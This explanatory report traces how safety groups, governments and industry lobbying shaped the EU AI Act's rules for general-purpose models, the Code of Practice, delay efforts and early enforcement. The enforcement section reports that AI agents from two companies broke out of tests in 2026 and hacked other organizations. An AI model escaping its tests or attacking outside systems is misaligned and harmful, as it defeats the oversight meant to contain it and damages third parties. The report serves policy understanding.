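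The matching numbers are weak evidence of influence, because the institute wrote in its paper that France was already considering moving the article to 4a. The paper's definition of general-purpose AI also closely follows Slovenia's, so in that case the lobbyists borrowed from the legislators. Others had objected too, in what the New Statesman describes as a broader backlash. It quotes Lilian Edwards, a law professor, who said Slovenia's text put all the liability on small companies.

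Even so, this is probably the safety groups' best claim to credit in Brussels. France changed the text six months before ChatGPT came out, when few politicians were paying attention and a small team with technical knowledge could be useful. According to a NEWS.am summary of a Politico article, Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German conservative Axel Voss, said the institute's three-person Brussels team was "rather pragmatic" and had legal and technical expertise.

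Parliament's actions after ChatGPT's release are harder to credit to lobbying. In June 2023 Parliament adopted Article 28b, which required developers of "foundation models" (another name for general-purpose models) to reduce foreseeable risks and involve independent experts in testing. The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) attributes the separate rules for these models to ChatGPT's arrival. Researchers best known for studying present-day harms also wanted general-purpose models covered, and more than 50 people and organizations joined them, according to the AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act*.

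### Three governments try to remove the rules

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for foundation models in place of binding duties, with no penalties at first. A parliamentary official called this "a declaration of war", according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). The three countries have nearly half the EU's population, so they needed only one more government to block the AI Act in the Council.

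France and Germany hoped that Mistral and Aleph Alpha, their leading AI startups, would catch up with American companies. The Centre for Future Generations replied in *Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future* that the companies able to build the riskiest systems would end up the least regulated. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* argued that companies could ignore a voluntary code, and pointed out that X, formerly Twitter, had left the EU's code on disinformation.

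In its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), The Future Society tried to show that binding rules were affordable. It estimated that complying with Article 28b would cost the developer of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations about €824,000, or 1.34% of its investment in the model. For GPT-4, the share was 0.22%. The calculation included five extra staff for three months at San Francisco salaries, an outside evaluation and the paperwork.

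The estimate is good evidence against the claim that startups could not afford to comply, since Mistral had raised €105 million within weeks of its founding. But it leaves out what a company would lose if a bad test result forced it to delay a model or reduce its capabilities. Those losses could be much larger and are probably what developers feared most.

The negotiators reached a deal in December that kept binding duties and made a code of practice one way to meet them. Parliament was probably most responsible for this outcome, because the Act needed its consent and its negotiators had walked out of a meeting over the issue. Safety groups and an association representing 45,000 small digital businesses also helped.

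### What the Act requires

All developers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, must also test the models (including by trying to make them misbehave), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the usual threshold in American state laws.

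| What advocates asked for | What the Act says |
|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models in the law itself (Future of Life Institute) | Included |
| Stricter rules for models trained with more computing power (The Future Society) | Included |
| Strict binding duties from 10²⁴ operations (The Future Society) | Stricter duties normally start at 10²⁵ |
| An outside check before sale (Future of Life Institute) | Not required |
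| Checks on who uses a model and how (Future of Life Institute) | Not required |
| A new EU agency (Future of Life Institute) | An AI Office inside the Commission |

The Future Society can claim some credit for the compute tiers, although Parliament had already adopted a version of the idea in June 2023. The group published a detailed plan for tiers, *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023), on September 27 and discussed the Act with a Commission official on October 6. By October 17, the press was reporting that negotiators were considering tiers.

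The higher threshold greatly reduced coverage at first. The Future Society counted ten models that companies had trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by December 2023, but only two with more than 10²⁵. The difference matters less now because developers use far more computing power for their leading models.

Industry did not get everything it wanted either. Google (2023) opposed a compute threshold and wanted voluntary codes to determine which models the rules covered. The Act includes a threshold, and its code only helps developers comply with duties they already have.

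### The Code of Practice

The AI Office appointed independent experts to write the code, and nearly 1,000 people and organizations took part, including AI companies, safety groups and rights groups. Yoshua Bengio chaired one working group, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, was vice-chair of another. People worried about catastrophic risk therefore helped write the text, which usually gives more influence than commenting on it.

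The code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The first draft, in November 2024, listed six such risks, including large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, in March 2025, companies had to assess only four: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The final version kept these four and added an instruction for companies to look for others. The shorter list was a much bigger loss for rights groups than for safety groups, whose main concerns all stayed on it.

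Companies lobbied hard to weaken the code. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, and argues that large technology companies succeeded in weakening the text. The US government also objected in April 2025, and the Commission missed its May deadline. The Future Society published five recommendations for improving the third draft.

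The final code, published on July 10, 2025, requires outside evaluation, with exceptions. That is a partial win for safety groups, since Microsoft had asked in 2023 to remove references to independent experts from the Act. The code also requires companies to report the theft of a model's weights within five days, which goes further than the California and New York laws.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to obey the AI Act, but it must show its compliance another way.

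### The push to delay the Act

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the Act and postpone its rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. POLITICO's *The EU promised to lead on regulating artificial intelligence* (2025) attributed the proposal to pressure from the United States and technology companies. Euronews (2025) reported that two watchdogs, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, had blamed industry lobbying for the earlier debate about pausing the Act.

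Safety groups had less at stake than consumer and rights groups, because the proposal left the main duties for frontier developers in place. The Future of Life Institute covered the negotiations in its biweekly newsletter on the Act, which helps other advocates keep up. One round of talks collapsed in spring 2026, mainly over machinery and medical devices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2 as planned.

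### The first enforcement cases

According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €30 billion in revenue could owe €900 million, far more than the maximum fines in the American state laws.

The first targets are likely to be OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke out of tests in 2026 and hacked other organizations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The office's requests to leading developers cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic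 replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies as of December 6 and could open formal investigations that month or in January.

The cases may fail because the Act exempts research, and the agents escaped during testing. The Commission could argue that the companies assessed their risks badly, but some lawyers doubt that the Act reaches that far. In 2023 Microsoft asked negotiators to exempt foundation models that were not yet on the market. If the companies win on the research exemption, the EU will have little power over a dangerous model until its developer starts selling it, which is a serious gap for anyone worried about loss of control.

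### A few staff against €151 million

The digital industry spent €151 million on EU lobbying in 2025, up from €113 million in 2023, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). The 2025 figure is about 75 times The Future Society's 2023 budget, though it includes lobbying on privacy, competition and many other subjects. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, 84 with industry and 12 with civil society, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. The group campaigns against corporate lobbying, but its counts come from public records.

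The AI Act covers frontier models despite well-funded industry lobbying, partly because businesses disagreed with one another. Small companies that build on other firms' models wanted the developers of those models to share the regulatory burden, so safety groups had commercial allies that they often lack in Washington.

Corporate Europe Observatory also argues that talk of existential risk helped large companies by giving them access to politicians and distracting from the harm AI already does. This is a weak criticism of the Future of Life Institute's work on the Act, since the institute asked for outside checks that Microsoft and Google resisted. It applies better to the code, where discrimination was removed from the risks every company had to assess.

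The spending gap probably matters more now that the main rules are law. A group with two full-time staff can write a good amendment but cannot attend every standards meeting for years. The AI Office has sought outside contractors, through a €9.08 million tender, to assess model risks and support its monitoring, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. That could make the office less dependent on AI companies' accounts of their own models, provided the contractors do not depend on those companies for work.
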